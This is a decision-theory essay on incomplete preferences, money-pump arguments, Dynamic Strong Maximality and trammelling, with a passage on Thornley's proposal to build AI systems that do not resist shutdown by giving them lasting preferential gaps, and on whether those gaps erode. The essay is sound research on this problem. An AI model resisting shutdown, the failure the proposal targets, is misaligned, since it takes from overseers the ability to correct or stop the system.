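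Someone who accepts separability could also ask why the agent should break the tie this way rather than by tossing a coin. But a coin toss has no more to do with the value of A− and B than the agent's history does, so if the agent may decide by tossing a coin, it may also decide by its history. The objector can reply that tossing a coin is optional, while DSM is supposed to be binding. This seems right, since violating DSM isn't irrational just because following it does no harm.

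A better reason to adopt the rule applies before the first choice, when A is still available. Suppose the woman plans to toss two fair coins. If the first lands heads, she will keep A. If it lands tails, she will take B, and the second coin will decide whether she later swaps B for A−. She could instead toss both coins now and keep A if the original plan would have given her A−, leaving the other results the same. By the ordinary dominance principle for lotteries, she should prefer the new plan. The same reasoning works for any probabilities, so if a way of picking gives her some chance of A−, she should prefer another that gives her none.

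This argument depends only on the future, so a defender of separability can accept it. It gives her a reason to settle on a safe plan at the start, and she then only needs to keep to it when she doesn't prefer to do otherwise. It doesn't prove that she must still refuse A− once she has joined the orchestra, because the better plan required her to keep A and she can no longer do that.

So the objection has some force against treating DSM as a requirement of rationality at every square, but much less against adopting it as a policy. An agent that wants to avoid regret can follow DSM without ending up worse off by its own preferences, as long as it remembers enough of the tree.

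| Rule | What the agent needs to know | Does avoiding regret require transitivity? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inertia | What it has now and what is on offer | Strict preference must be transitive, and new options must not depend on what the agent has. Acyclicity is enough to avoid ending up worse off than at the start |
| Thornley's policy | What it turned down earlier | Strict preference must be transitive, or the policy can conflict with present preferences |
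| Caprice rule | The results of all available series of trades | Yes, and the rule builds it in |
| DSM, naive or sophisticated | The whole tree, including the parts it can no longer reach | Not in a known tree, where Suzumura consistency is enough. Unforeseen options can still cause unavoidable regret unless strict preference is transitive |
| Resolute choice | The whole tree at the start, and afterwards the plan it adopted | Not in a known tree, where acyclicity is enough if the agent adopts a maximal plan |

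## Do these rules make the preferences complete in practice?

To avoid regret, an agent must refuse some options that its preferences alone would let it take. Once the woman choosing between law and music has given up the better-paid legal job, A, for the orchestra, B, she must refuse the lower-paid legal job, A−. Someone who saw only that refusal might conclude that she prefers B to A−. After enough such refusals, she may act just like an agent with complete preferences. This process, in which repeated choices shrink the set of options that an agent may still pick arbitrarily, is called trammelling.

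AI researchers care about this because Thornley has proposed a way to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and it relies on the systems having lasting preferential gaps. If the gaps disappear as a system makes choices, the proposal may fail.

### A contract between subagents

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences could do better by those preferences if it filled the gaps in advance. Wentworth and Lorell model such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences and a veto. The committee prefers one option to another only if every member does, and it has a gap wherever the members disagree.

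Their committee consists of two people, John and David, who have to share a pizza. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. This is the souring case, with pepperoni as A, mushroom as A− and anchovy as B. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. So they can be stuck with mushroom even when two swaps would have led to pepperoni.

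Wentworth and Lorell suggest that John and David sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on the first swap, and in return David gives up his on the second. This could be a bad deal for David if the second offer is much more common than the first, so the contract can use chance to balance the two concessions.

For example, suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will then get both offers in order. Without a contract, they keep what they started with. Under the contract, John always allows the first swap, and a coin toss decides whether David allows the second. They still end with anchovy half the time, but the other half they end with pepperoni instead of mushroom. John's expected utility rises from 1.5 to 2, and David's from 2 to 2.5.

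Suitable probabilities exist whenever both offers have some chance of arriving. They are more likely to end up with anchovy if John gives up his veto more often, and less likely if David does. They can therefore set one probability to 1 and adjust the other until the two effects cancel.

After the contract, no topping has a gap with both mushroom and pepperoni. If David keeps his veto, a gap remains between anchovy and pepperoni, but treating it as a tie would make no practical difference. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps like those in the souring case are unstable, because an agent can always gain by filling them.

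### Does the agent need the contract?

In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that the gain exists only because the committee follows a poor rule. The committee's veto is a form of inertia, and inertia also made the woman miss the job as the orchestra's lawyer. Under his Caprice rule, an agent that starts with mushroom and foresees both offers never keeps mushroom, because it could get pepperoni instead, so a contract can't improve the agent's results by replacing mushroom with pepperoni.

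An agent that doesn't foresee the offers may keep mushroom. But it also doesn't know that it missed anything, so Thornley thinks the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

This leaves a case that Wentworth and Lorell mention, in which the agent is short-sighted but a far-sighted designer, or a process such as evolution, shapes its preferences beforehand. Thornley accepts that filling the gaps can help here, but only if some opportunities are more likely than others. Suppose the woman takes a legal job with probability p and otherwise a musical one. Half the time, taking the musical job would have given her access to a better-paid legal job. The other half, taking the legal job would have given her access to a better-paid musical one. Her chance of missing an improvement on the job she takes is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 whatever p is, so a designer can't lower it by making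 her always choose music. But if the first situation arises 60% of the time, always choosing music lowers the chance to 40%.

Wentworth replies that agents rarely know in advance which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as part of a gamble. If there is an even chance that the agent will be offered pepperoni after it takes anchovy, accepting anchovy is a gamble whose result depends on whether the offer comes and what the agent would then do. The agent accepts anchovy if it prefers this gamble to mushroom. Otherwise, it can keep mushroom without choosing anything worse by its own preferences.

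Wentworth also points out that in Thornley's examples the agent never actively prefers to keep its gaps. This seems a more serious problem, because if an agent loses nothing by filling its gaps, even a small incentive might make it do so. Thornley grants that this indifference remains an issue for his proposal.

Another objection in the same discussion is that the Caprice rule fills the gaps in the agent's preferences anyway, one at a time, as the agent makes decisions. Thornley agrees that the agent's preferences become more complete as it chooses, but says they would become fully complete only after it had been able to choose from a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never happen. How far the process goes depends on what the agent can foresee.

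### An unforeseen second offer

If the woman knows from the start that A− will follow B, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) permits her to end with A or B, but not A−. When she later has to take B over A−, she loses no freedom she had at the start. Petersen therefore argues that there is no trammelling in a tree the agent knows. He extends the argument to trees with chance events, since a plan already specifies what the agent will do in each contingency.

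His Example 6 is different because the second offer is unforeseen. The woman first sees only A and B and picks B. Then A− becomes available. If this were a separate problem, she could pick either B or A−, but she has already passed up A, so she has to refuse A−.

Petersen counts this as trammelling. The agent's transitive preferences ensure that she still has an option without regret, but she has only one, so her choice is no longer arbitrary.

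To deal with such cases, Petersen extends DSM to a rule he calls Global-DSM. When new options appear, the agent attaches the new part of the decision tree to the old one at the point it has reached. The rule again has two clauses:

- (i) The option must be acceptable among those available in the new part of the tree.
- (ii) Among the options that satisfy (i), the agent must pick one that no other such option beat from the first square of the combined tree.

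As with DSM, the second clause has to refer to what Strong Maximality permits, but in this case on the combined tree. In Example 6, Strong Maximality permits A and B, and only B is still available.

The combined tree leaves out anything the agent might have discovered on branches they didn't take. If the woman had kept A, she might later have discovered something even better, but she can't consider that.

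If an agent has transitive preferences and can always keep what it has, the avoidability proof guarantees it an option without regret, and Global-DSM requires it to pick such an option. Clause (ii) rules out only options that would have brought regret.

### How much freedom is left?

Trammelling does not occur in trees that grow without adding new outcomes (Petersen, Proposition 7). Suppose the woman considers A, A− and B at the start and joins the orchestra. She then learns that both legal jobs are still open. She may stay in the orchestra or take A, just as she could have chosen either job at the start.

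Proposition 8 covers new outcomes, assuming transitive preferences and no chance events. If the agent has gaps between all the available options and prefers no other outcome, available or not, to any of them, its choice among them stays arbitrary however the tree has grown. This is because clause (ii) excludes an option only if the agent prefers something else in the combined tree to it.

To count the options protected in this way, Petersen sorts all options into comparability classes. The agent can compare any two options in the same class, but no two options from different classes. By Proposition 9, at least as many options are protected as there are classes, because no option in a class is preferable to the best one, and no option outside the class is comparable with it. By Corollary 2, whenever the best options from all the classes are available together, the agent may choose arbitrarily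 among at least as many options as there are classes.

Suppose the woman ranks three legal jobs (L1, L2, L3) and three musical jobs (M1, M2, M3), each from best to worst, with a gap between every legal job and every musical one. She first sees L2 and M2, then the other jobs one at a time. She can always keep her current job, but she can't get back any job she gives up.

| Jobs she can choose between | Better job she gave up earlier | What Global-DSM permits | What she does |
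| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 and M2 | none | either | takes M2 |
| M2 and L3 | L2, which is better than L3 | M2 only | keeps M2 |
| M2 and L1 | none | either | takes L1 |
| L1 and M3 | M2, which is better than M3 | L1 only | keeps L1 |
| L1 and M1 | none | either | takes either |

She has a gap at all five steps but a free choice at only three. Once she has reached L1 and M1, she may choose freely between them no matter how often they come up again. There are two classes and two protected options, as Proposition 9 requires.

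Of the nine pairs of a legal and a musical job, the guarantee covers only L1 and M1. She could lose her free choice between the jobs in any other pair. For example, if she once gave up L2 for M3, she has to refuse L3, even though she has a gap between L3 and M3. With two careers and a hundred salary levels in each, the guarantee covers only one pair in 10,000.

However, she doesn't lose her free choice in all the other pairs at once, and she often regains some freedom when better jobs turn up. After giving up L2, for example, she has to refuse L3 but not L1. If salaries could always rise further, neither career would have a best job, so Proposition 9 wouldn't protect any of her free choices. She would still have a free choice between a legal job and a music job whenever each was at least as good as any she had given up in the same career. But if L3 is the only legal job that ever comes up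 after she has given up L2 for M2, she will choose music every time.

### When the classes overlap

The options can be sorted into classes only if comparability is transitive, meaning that an agent that can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. The souring case meets this condition, with A and A− in one class and B in the other.

A mixed option can prevent us from sorting the options into classes, even if the woman's preferences are transitive. Let C be a post that combines legal work with playing in the orchestra, but pays so badly that she prefers A, A− and B to it. She can then compare A with C and C with B, but still can't compare A with B. Proposition 9 no longer applies, but Proposition 8 still protects her choice between A and B, because she prefers no other option to either of them.

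Now suppose that C is well paid and she prefers it to the other three jobs. Proposition 8 then no longer protects any choice between two options. Once C becomes available she has to take it, and if she can keep it she never again has an arbitrary choice among these options. She has no reason to complain, since she has the job she prefers, but the gaps in her preferences no longer affect what she does.

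Petersen notes that transitive comparability is not in general equivalent to transitive preference. It is also demanding in practice. The woman may have a gap between the orchestra and a legal job at $60,000, but prefer a legal job at $200,000 to the orchestra. She can compare the two legal jobs, so transitive comparability requires that she can compare either both or neither with the orchestra. The bounds in Proposition 9 and Corollary 2 therefore apply only when no improvement to an option within its class, however large, would make it comparable with an option in another class.

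### Permitted and actual choices

Wentworth has a more basic objection to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. As he understands DSM, the agent somehow picks one of several permissible plans at the start, and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. It may be unknown beforehand which plan the agent will pick, but he doesn't think this keeps its preferences incomplete. In his view, all the trammelling happens at the first step.

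Petersen relies on Bradley's distinction between permissible, mandatory and actual choices. The woman's choice of B over A need not show a preference, because A was permissible too, and both would still have been permissible if A had come with a slightly higher salary.

Petersen and Wentworth seem to be talking about different things. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) distinguishes psychological preferences, which we naturally take to be incomplete, from preferences revealed by choice, which we don't naturally see that way. Petersen's argument is about what the agent's underlying preferences allow. Wentworth says that for the shutdown problem he cares about what the agent actually does, and that a gap in its preferences is of little use to him if it never affects its behaviour.

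A longer series of choices shows why this matters. Suppose that on each of ten days the woman can either play music for an hour or work for pay. The pay is $10 on one day, $20 on another, and so on up to $100, and she knows the schedule in advance. She prefers one outcome to another if it gives her more money or more music and no less of the other. If one outcome gives her more money and the other gives her more music, she has a gap between them.

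There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, but DSM permits only 11. If she works on four days, for example, they must be the four best-paid days, because any other four would bring in less money for the same amount of music. The same reasoning applies to every number of working days from zero to ten, so DSM permits one plan for each.

Each of these plans is also what someone with a fixed price for an hour of music would choose. A person who values an hour at $65 works on the days that pay $70, $80, $90 and $100, and plays on the others. The woman has no such price, but if she plays on the day that pays $60, she can't then work on the day that pays $50, so she acts as if she had one.

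Petersen can correctly say that all 11 plans were permissible on the first morning and that she didn't lose any of them by choosing. But this doesn't help someone who has to predict or influence what she does later in the week, and Wentworth's description fits her behaviour on those days well. That description matters more the further ahead an agent can see, because the agent then commits itself, in effect, to such a price for longer.

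### Drawing a utility function at random

Wentworth's description suggests the conjecture that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts like one that draws a utility function at random before it starts and then keeps it. Every function it could draw matches the agent's strict preferences, but the functions rank options differently where the agent has a preferential gap, as under the Caprice rule.

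Sets of utility functions are a common way to represent incomplete preferences. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (2020) cites results on such representations by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok for lotteries, and by Evren and Ok for preferences without lotteries. But such a set doesn't by itself determine how an agent chooses when the functions rank the options differently. The conjecture adds that the agent chooses as if it had settled on one of the functions.

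For a single known tree without chance events, the conjecture is correct about which outcomes the agent can reach, if the agent could draw any coherent extension. An agent with transitive preferences that follows DSM ends with a maximal option. The argument about Petersen's comparison with coherent extensions showed that some extension ranks this option at the top, so an agent that drew that extension could have ended with the same option. Conversely, the top option in any coherent extension is maximal, so DSM permits it.

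The conjecture fails when options are unforeseen. Suppose the woman takes B over A, believing the choice to be final. The law firm then unexpectedly offers her A again, and she switches. Finally, a better-paid musical job, B+, turns up, but she stays in law. Global-DSM permits all three choices, and she has no regret, because she doesn't prefer B or B+ to A.

No single utility function fits these choices. If she had complete preferences, the first two choices would mean that A and B were tied. Since she prefers B+ to B, she would also prefer B+ to A and would have taken it. (If she had foreseen all the offers, a function that ranked A at the top would explain her behaviour, because the move to the orchestra would just have been a detour.)

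Letting her draw a new function whenever something unforeseen turns up would explain these three choices, but it would not save the conjecture, because it would also let her take A− in Example 6, which Global-DSM forbids. She could first draw a function that ranks B above A and then one that ranks A− above B. An agent that follows Global-DSM is therefore freer than one that keeps its first draw, but less free than one that makes a new draw after every surprise.

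Chance makes a difference even in a known tree. Suppose the woman scores a legal job at 10 for money and 0 for music, a musical job at 0 and 10, and a mixed job at 4 and 4. She prefers one job to another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one, so all three are permissible. If she instead drew a weighting of money against music at random and chose the job with the highest weighted average, she would never take the mixed job, because its average is always 4 and at least one of the other two always averages 5 or more.

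However, the mixed job is no longer permissible if she can toss a fair coin to choose between law and music and values gambles by their expected scores. The coin toss gives her expected scores of 5 and 5, which she prefers to the mixed job's 4 and 4. Randomisation therefore makes the conjecture more accurate here, much as it let John and David replace mushroom with pepperoni.

### Could an observer detect the gaps?

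An observer who chooses which offers to make could look for gaps. Suppose the woman has the legal job, A, and turns down B+, a better-paid version of the musical job, B. In a separate trial, she has B and turns down A+, a better-paid version of A. A fixed utility function would have to rank A at least as high as B+, and B at least as high as A+. This is impossible, because B+ is better than B and A+ is better than A.

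The test is harder for an observer who can't choose the menus. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) find in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that without completeness, it becomes computationally hard to check whether choices are compatible with maximising a preference.

DSM permits the woman to turn down both offers but doesn't require it. It also permits her to choose music every time, which would never reveal a gap. Anyone who wants the gaps to show in an agent's behaviour therefore has to add a rule for choosing among the permissible plans, such as staying with the current kind of job where possible. Even with such a rule, she sometimes has to cross a gap to avoid regret, as in the case of the orchestra's lawyer.

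## Sequential arguments that preferences must be complete

Wentworth and Lorell's contract offers an agent a gain for filling the gaps in its preferences. Some philosophers and economists defend the stronger claim that an agent with gaps is irrational. They argue that in some decision trees its preferences make it choose badly even though it knows the whole tree. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the most detailed argument of this kind. He accepts that the pump in the souring case doesn't establish the claim, since the woman choosing between law and music can always stay with the orchestra. He therefore builds a longer tree in which, he argues, rationality requires the agent to take every step towards a loss.

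### Looking ahead and taking precautions

The argument relies on two principles. The first is separability, which implies that options no longer within reach don't affect what the agent may rationally choose. The second is a precaution principle for cases where an agent can either take X or go on to a choice between Y and a soured version of X. If the agent knows the decision tree, prefers X to the soured version, and doesn't prefer Y to the soured version, then it must take X. In the souring case, the woman must therefore take the better-paid legal job, A, rather than go on to choose between the worse-paid one, A−, and the orchestra, B.

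Gustafsson derives the precaution principle from separability and three other premises:

- Going on and then taking A− is an irrational series of choices, because A was available.
- If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational can depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what it will in fact do.

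Suppose the woman goes on and then takes A−. By the first two premises, one of her choices was irrational. By separability, the second choice wasn't irrational, because A was no longer available and she didn't prefer B to A−, so the first was. By the third premise, going on would have been just as irrational if she had then taken B, so she must take A immediately.

Chang blames the second choice for the loss, Andreou blames the series as a whole, and Gustafsson blames the first choice, whatever follows it. In 2016, Gustafsson held that going on is irrational only if the agent then takes A−, but he now rejects that view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on the future.

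### The forcing money pump

Precaution protects the woman in the souring case, where she ends up with A, but it leads to a loss in Gustafsson's longer tree. Suppose she has a legal job at $60,000 and an exploiter makes her up to four offers. She prefers a higher salary within each career and has a gap between every legal job and every musical one.

| Square | She can take | Or she can |
| --- | --- | --- |
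| 1 | A− (law, $59,000) | go on to square 2 |
| 2 | A−− (law, $58,000) | go on to square 3 |
| 3 | B (music, $40,000) | go on to square 4 |
| 4 | B− (music, $39,000) | keep A (law, $60,000) |

She reasons backwards from the last square:

- At square 4, she has a gap between A and B−, so she might choose either.
- At square 3, she can take B or go on to a choice between A and B−, which is a soured version of B. She doesn't prefer A to B−, so precaution requires her to take B.
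- At square 2, going on would therefore lead to B. She has a gap between B and A−−, so she might take A−− or go on.
- At square 1, she can take A− or go on to what is in effect a choice between B and A−−, a soured version of A−. Precaution requires her to take A−.

She ends up in law at $59,000, although she could have kept her $60,000 job by refusing every offer. Gustafsson adds that if her preferences don't change when the sums of money change slightly, the exploiter can link many such trees together and, at the start, charge her a large sum to go away.

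The tree includes soured versions of both careers, so Gustafsson assumes that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it also remains under some way of making the other worse. This seems mild. If the woman has a gap because law pays better but music is more artistically satisfying, a small enough pay cut in either career will leave that conflict in place. An exception might be a gap between existing and never existing, since it is hard to say what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. Gustafsson sets such cases aside.

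One might also doubt the woman's predictions about squares 3 and 4, because if she can get there only by choosing irrationally, she may have no reason to trust herself to choose rationally once she arrives. Gustafsson answers with a proof that assumes she trusts herself only at squares she can reach without an irrational choice. If she could reach square 4 this way, precaution would make it irrational to go on from square 3, which is a contradiction. If she could get only as far as square 3, she would take B there, and precaution would make it irrational to go on from square 1. If she could get only as far as square 2, she would take A−− there, and since she prefers A−, it would again be irrational to leave square 1. So she must take A− at the start.

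### Is precaution reasonable?

An obvious objection is that the woman can avoid the bad option when she gets to it. She can refuse all four offers and keep A without going against her preferences at any step or feeling regret at the end.

Gustafsson gives two reasons for precaution besides the derivation. First, if the woman in the original souring case ends with A−, she lost A through her first choice, since her second gave up only B, which she didn't prefer to A−. Second, if she goes on, she can't end with anything she prefers to A, because she prefers neither B nor A− to it, but she might end with A−, which is worse. He generalises this second reason into precautionary backward induction. This rule forbids a branch if something she might rationally end with there is worse than something she might rationally end with on the other branch, and nothing she might rationally end with on the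 other branch is worse than anything she might rationally end with on this one.

The second reason has some force if she has no idea what she will choose later. Even then, as with the coin toss between B and A−, the ordinary dominance principle doesn't require her to prefer A to the gamble. She does have a reason to choose a plan with no chance of ending in A−. Taking A is one such plan, but so is going on in order to take B. Precaution forbids the second, although she prefers neither plan to the other.

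Precaution looks worse if she knows what she will do. Suppose she always settles a gap in favour of law, and is certain she would keep A at square 4. Precaution still forbids her to go on from square 3, to protect her from a musical job at $39,000 that she knows she won't take. Without this prohibition she could count on reaching A, so she would have no reason to give up $1,000 at square 1.

Gustafsson grants that such cases may seem puzzling, but replies that his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent expects, so it should be no less plausible when she is certain. He suspects they puzzle us because we think it would be irrational for her to break her own tie-breaking rule, which is a way of denying separability.

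But one could also question his first premise. Suppose the woman has excellent grounds for believing that she will take B at the second square, and then to her own surprise takes A−. Under the premise, this series of choices is irrational because she knew the tree. But she was wrong about what she would do, which mattered just as much. If we would excuse a reasonable mistake about which jobs were on offer, we might excuse this one too. The premise would then cover only agents who go on without good reason to expect that they will choose safely. This restriction is compatible with the third premise, under which the rationality of a choice can depend on expectations.

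Rabinowicz has challenged the second premise. As Gustafsson reports, he models an agent with preference gaps as undecided between several complete rankings. One might rank B above A and A above A−, and another might rank A above A− and A− above B. The first ranking supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A−, so neither swap seems irrational. But both rankings put A above A−, so making both swaps does seem irrational. Gustafsson objects that a requirement which applies only to the series can't guide the agent, because it never requires her to act differently at any particular moment. If it does require her to refuse A− at the second square, then taking A− is an irrational choice, and the example doesn't refute the premise.

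This reply is persuasive, but it makes the argument depend more on separability. Someone who agrees that one of the two choices must be irrational can still say it is the second, as Chang does.

### A tree with no safe branch

A shorter tree, which Gustafsson takes from *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988) by the economist Peter Hammond, also shows how much depends on separability. At the first square, the woman chooses between two branches. The first leads to a choice between A− and B, and the second to a choice between A and B−. On the first branch she might pick A−, although she could have had A on the second. On the second she might pick B−, although she could have had B on the first. Precaution doesn't help, because both branches carry the same risk.

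Gustafsson doesn't base his case on this tree, since an exploiter might do no more than move her from law to music. But his derivation extends naturally to it. If ending with A− or B− in this tree is also the result of an irrational series, then both branches are irrational for the same reason that going on was irrational in the souring case, and she has no rational first choice.

A defender of completeness could conclude that her preferences are irrational, because they leave her with nothing rational to do. But it is at least as natural to conclude that one of the premises is false, since the tree contains two good outcomes, A and B, and she can reach either without acting against her preferences. If she may not take A− when A was on the other branch, and may not take B− when B was, then she ends up with A or B on either branch and the problem disappears. Only separability rules out this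 solution.

### Keeping to a plan

A binding, backward-looking rule also blocks the forcing pump. Of the five outcomes in that tree, only A and B are maximal. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) therefore refuses the first two offers. At square 3 it either takes B or continues, and if it continues, it keeps A at square 4.

Gustafsson's defence of separability is mainly an attack on resolute choice. He considers several versions in *Money-Pump Arguments*:

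| How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
| --- | --- |
| It acts against its present preferences | This is irrational at the moment of choice |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it has to do this to avoid exploitation, its original preferences were at fault |
| It makes itself unable to deviate | Binding itself is a further option, which the original tree doesn't contain |
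| It comes to care about keeping to plans, or about not being exploited | A past decision is no reason in itself, and a lost opportunity is a sunk cost |
| It follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | Deviating is not irrational if the agent has no preference against it |

The last version, which Rabinowicz proposed in 1995, matters most for gaps and is close to DSM. Gustafsson grants that it would block his pump if rationality required it. But suppose the woman planned to keep A and has reached square 4. Her only reason for not planning to take B− was presumably that B was available and better. B is no longer available, and she doesn't prefer A to B−, so it is unclear what would be irrational about taking B− now.

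The economist Mark Machina has an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to just giving it to one of them. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. This seems right, and it means that the example gives little support to DSM, since a legal job at $59,000 isn't a worse job for someone who could once have had $60,000.

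The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson seems to give his agents no memory. The post is about his argument against cyclic preferences, but the same objection could also be raised here. Under separability, however, the woman may remember every offer she refused, but these memories give her no reason to choose differently.

The philosopher David Gauthier defends plans more directly. He argues that an agent that follows its plan may get something it prefers to what it would have got without the plan. Gustafsson replies that this no longer matters once the agent prefers to deviate, because the plan has then stopped serving its ends. That is a good reply when the agent does prefer to deviate, but at square 4 the woman doesn't prefer B− to A, so the plan still serves her ends as well as any alternative. Gauthier's defence therefore works better for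 preferential gaps than for the cyclic preferences that Gustafsson also discusses.

It doesn't show that taking B− would be irrational, and Gustafsson needs only the assumption that taking it is permissible. If keeping to the plan is permissible but not required, his derivation of precaution still works, and the woman acts irrationally when she goes on from square 3. But if she goes on and keeps to her plan, she ends with $60,000, while if she obeys precaution from the start, she ends with $59,000. Gustafsson would blame her preferences, since with complete preferences she could satisfy all his principles without loss. His argument establishes that gaps in preferences conflict with the combination of these principles. It is less clear that preferences should have no gaps, since precaution is meant to protect her from a loss but here causes one.

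### Hammond's argument from consequences

Hammond's best-known argument for completeness, from *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), doesn't involve exploitation. It concerns how an agent behaves across all finite decision trees. Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, summarises the simplest version, in which every outcome is certain. The argument has two conditions:

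- Consequentialism: if two trees offer the same outcomes, the agent's behaviour must lead to the same outcomes in both.
- Dynamic consistency: at any later square, the agent must behave as it would if the tree began there.

He proves that an agent satisfies both conditions in every such tree only if it chooses according to a complete and transitive ranking.

Completeness follows directly from the way Hammond defines preferences by choices. In a tree that offers only two options, the agent has to do something, so it must find at least one of them acceptable. If it finds only one acceptable, it counts as preferring that one, and if it finds both acceptable, it counts as indifferent. The method therefore treats every gap in the agent's preferences as indifference. Transitivity is the substantial part of the result. In the souring case, the method makes the woman indifferent between A and B and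 between B and A−, although she prefers A to A−, which violates transitivity.

Three trees show how Hammond's conditions exclude her behaviour. Each offers A, A− and B in a different order. Dynamic consistency means that she treats the second square as a fresh choice. The last column lists every set of outcomes her behaviour could then allow, depending on whether she finds one or both options acceptable at the first square.

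| First square | Second square | Acceptable at the second square | Outcomes her behaviour could allow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, or go on | A− or B | both | only A; A− and B; all three |
| A−, or go on | A or B | both | only A−; A and B; all three |
| B, or go on | A or A− | A | only B; only A; A and B |

Consequentialism requires the same set in all three trees, but no set appears in every row, so she violates one of the conditions whatever she does at the first squares.

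This proof no longer works if she may consider options she has passed up. Under DSM, she refuses A− at the second square of the first tree because she passed up A, and her behaviour can then allow exactly A and B in every row. She satisfies consequentialism, since the arrangement of the tree doesn't affect where she may end up. She violates only dynamic consistency in Hammond's sense, because she treats a choice between A− and B differently depending on whether she could have had A. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends a similar position, in which a resolute agent doesn't treat each later square as a new problem.

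The second condition, separability, does not follow from the first, though Hammond's word "consequentialism" can make it seem to, by suggesting that lost options cannot matter if only consequences do. A rule that takes lost options into account can still be about consequences, since it selects among the outcomes of the whole tree. Excluding such a rule requires the assumption that only the consequences still within reach matter, which is separability.

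*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) gives a more recent version of the argument, based on regret. An agent marks some options on every menu as regrettable, but never all of them. Hammond considers an agent whose behaviour leads, from every square of every tree, to exactly the outcomes that are not regrettable on the menu of what it can still reach. When outcomes are certain, such an agent must again have a complete and transitive ranking. With chance and uncertainty, further conditions follow, including the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Hammond distinguishes predictable regret from regret caused by bad luck or by options missing from the agent's model of the tree.

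This is consistent with the earlier finding that an agent with gaps can avoid regret in any tree it knows, because Hammond measures regret at each square only against what the agent can still reach. At the last square of the souring case, only A− and B remain. Neither is regrettable on that menu, so he requires the woman's behaviour to allow both. But A− is regrettable when we count everything she could have had. DSM avoids that regret by allowing only B.

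Hammond's conditions are also about behaviour. An agent with gaps in its preferences could satisfy these conditions by settling every gap according to one fixed coherent extension, without acquiring the preferences in that extension. His theorem would then describe the agent's behaviour but not its preferences. Hammond himself wrote in 1996 that his results "do not really justify Bayesian rationality" and only challenge critics to explain how they would make sequential decisions. DSM is an answer to that challenge.

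### Seidenfeld's reply

In the same year as Hammond's paper, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that an agent can give up completeness without becoming incoherent over time. *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (Seidenfeld 1988) compares two ways of relaxing expected utility theory, giving up independence and giving up ordering, which includes completeness. Independence is the condition that a preference between two prospects survives when we mix each of them with the same third prospect. According to the *Editors' Note* to the exchange that followed, Seidenfeld held that giving up independence leads to a kind of sequential incoherence that Isaac Levi's way of giving up ordering avoids.

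Levi represents an agent by a set of probability and utility functions, and counts an option as admissible if at least one combination of them ranks it highest. If one combination favours the legal job and another favours the musical one, both jobs are admissible.

Seidenfeld's test concerns indifference at later squares. Suppose a person is indifferent between $40 and a certain gamble. Replacing the gamble with $40 at a later square should not change which of her plans are admissible at the start. But it can if she violates independence, because she may care which of the two is part of a larger lottery even though she is indifferent between them on their own. An agent of Levi's kind doesn't have this problem, because it is indifferent between two prospects only if every combination of its functions ranks them equally. Replacing one with the other therefore leaves all its rankings of plans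 unchanged.

The test never requires the woman to replace B with A−, because she has a gap between them and is not indifferent. Hammond treats two options as indifferent whenever the agent finds both acceptable, so her choices among A, A− and B look inconsistent to him. Seidenfeld instead treats options as interchangeable only if the agent is truly indifferent. Steele (2010) also criticises Hammond's argument in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, and identifies the crux of Seidenfeld's argument as how an agent models its future choices between "indifferent" branches.

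Not everyone accepts the test. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz (2000) notes that a critic of independence could naturally complain that the test begs the question, and he disputes a proof that Seidenfeld gave in support of it. But the dispute concerns whether giving up independence is incoherent. Even if the test is too strict, agents with gaps in their preferences still pass it.

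Seidenfeld seems right on the narrower point. A gap differs from a tie in how it responds to small improvements, and Hammond's method ignores this difference from the start. But passing Seidenfeld's test doesn't protect an agent from regret. If the woman goes on in the souring case and applies Levi's rule afresh to A− and B, both are admissible, so she may take A−. To prevent that, she needs a further rule, such as one that takes her earlier options into account.

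### Two bets

The same pattern can arise when an agent's preferences are incomplete because its probabilities are imprecise. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga considers two bets on a claim, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse, so anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Suppose an agent cares only about money, knows that both offers are coming, and has a probability for the claim that ranges from 10% to 80%. The expected value of the first bet then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the second from −$7.50 to $10, so it seems that the agent may refuse both and end with nothing. An agent with a precise probability would never refuse both, because the first is worth refusing only at 60% or above and the second only at 40% or below. Elga concludes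 that rational probabilities are precise. One reply is that the agent may look back and, having refused the first bet, must accept the second. This blocks the argument but gives up separability. However, the agent doesn't have to look back, because under Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction it should accept the first bet. Refusing might leave it with nothing, which is worse than the sure $5 from both bets, but no combination of bets it might end with after accepting is worse than any it might end with after refusing. Elga's bets therefore resemble the non-forcing pump more than the forcing one.

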